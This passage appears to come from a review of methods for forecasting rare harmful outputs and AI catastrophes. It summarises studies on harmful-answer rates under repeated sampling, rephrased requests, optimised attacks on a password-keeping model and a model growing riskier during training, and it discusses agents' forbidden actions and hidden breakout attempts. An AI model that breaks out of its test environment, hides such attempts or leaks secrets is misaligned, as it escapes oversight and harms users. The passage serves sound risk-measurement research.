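Another way to get more from a small sample is to measure how close each case came to failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request when asked once might still comply once in a thousand tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

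Asking so many times takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict the worst result in a much larger set of requests. Suppose that in a small test, one request in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻³ chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in requests. One request in 10,000 would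 then have an exponent of 2.25, or at least about a 0.6% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 100,000 would have an exponent of about 1.69, or at least about a 2% chance. In practice, the researchers plot the ten riskiest requests in the test on a scale where this pattern forms a straight line, and fit a line to them.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test results. But some forecasts were very poor, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten).

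All the requests in each experiment came from the same source. Real users and attackers change what they ask, and small changes can greatly affect the risk of a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a request about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

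*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) showed that the method can also fail when the source does not change. If one prompt in 100 million defeats a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. Extrapolating from ordinary prompts cannot reveal the danger if the rare ones work differently. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method of Jones and colleagues on eleven models, using real prompts marked as toxic. It underestimated the highest chance of an offensive reply for every model.

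Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide a set of tasks into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, use the small set to forecast the worst results in the large one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. They tried this in a game where a language model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords, while ordinary safety training reduced it less than sixfold. In a second experiment, where an agent crossed a grid with rare traps, the error fell 14-fold, about the same as with ordinary training.

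A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, much as a forecaster can improve a Brier score by influencing the outcome. In one version of the password game without a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a task's risk score. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks, and only on kinds of task used in training. An attack that nobody has thought of would still be missing from both sets.

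### Precursors and near misses

These methods extrapolate from likely to unlikely occurrences of one kind of failure. Forecasting a catastrophe from milder events requires a theory of how one leads to the other. Engineers use event trees, which start from an initial fault and give a probability to each branch on the way to disaster. With a single precursor,

risk of catastrophe = chance of precursor × chance that the precursor leads to catastrophe

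Suppose a forecaster estimates a 1% risk of catastrophe from a release by multiplying a 20% chance that the model breaks out of its test environment by a 5% chance that a breakout ends in catastrophe. Distinguishing a 20% breakout risk from a 40% one takes about 36 releases, far fewer than the 980 needed to distinguish a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 2% one.

But this tests only the first factor. Telling a 5% link from a 10% link takes about 185 breakouts. With one breakout per five releases, that requires about 925 releases, which removes almost all of the saving. Without those data, the link has to be estimated from expert judgement, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts often dispute both the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios and the values of key parameters.

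The link between precursors and catastrophes can also change. Training might stop a model from making clumsy, visible breakout attempts without removing its ability to make hidden ones. Precursors would then be rarer, but each one would be more dangerous. A catastrophe might also happen without a breakout, for example if a user gets a model's help with a weapon.

Near misses are still worth recording. The US nuclear regulator requires reports of many precursors even when they came nowhere near causing harm, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). For AI agents, Bouke separates how often an agent tries something forbidden from how often the attempt succeeds. If 5% of attempts succeed, there are 20 attempts for every success, so a forecast of attempts is much easier to test. But the success rate isn't fixed for a given system, because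 it depends on what the agent tries. In 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke examined, the system let the forbidden action through, but developers are probably less likely to publish reports of failed attempts.

Developers also act on precursors, so the same feedback occurs one step earlier. A developer that sees a high breakout forecast may strengthen the test environment, which makes the forecast look too high. It will also react to the breakouts themselves. For example, a monitor that shuts an agent down after its first blocked attempt prevents later attempts from succeeding, so the link between attempts and harm looks weaker than it would be without the monitor.

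Sealing the precursor forecasts, or testing a saved copy of the model under fixed conditions, would remove the first kind of feedback. The second kind is harder to avoid, because measuring how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe would require developers to let near misses unfold without stepping in.
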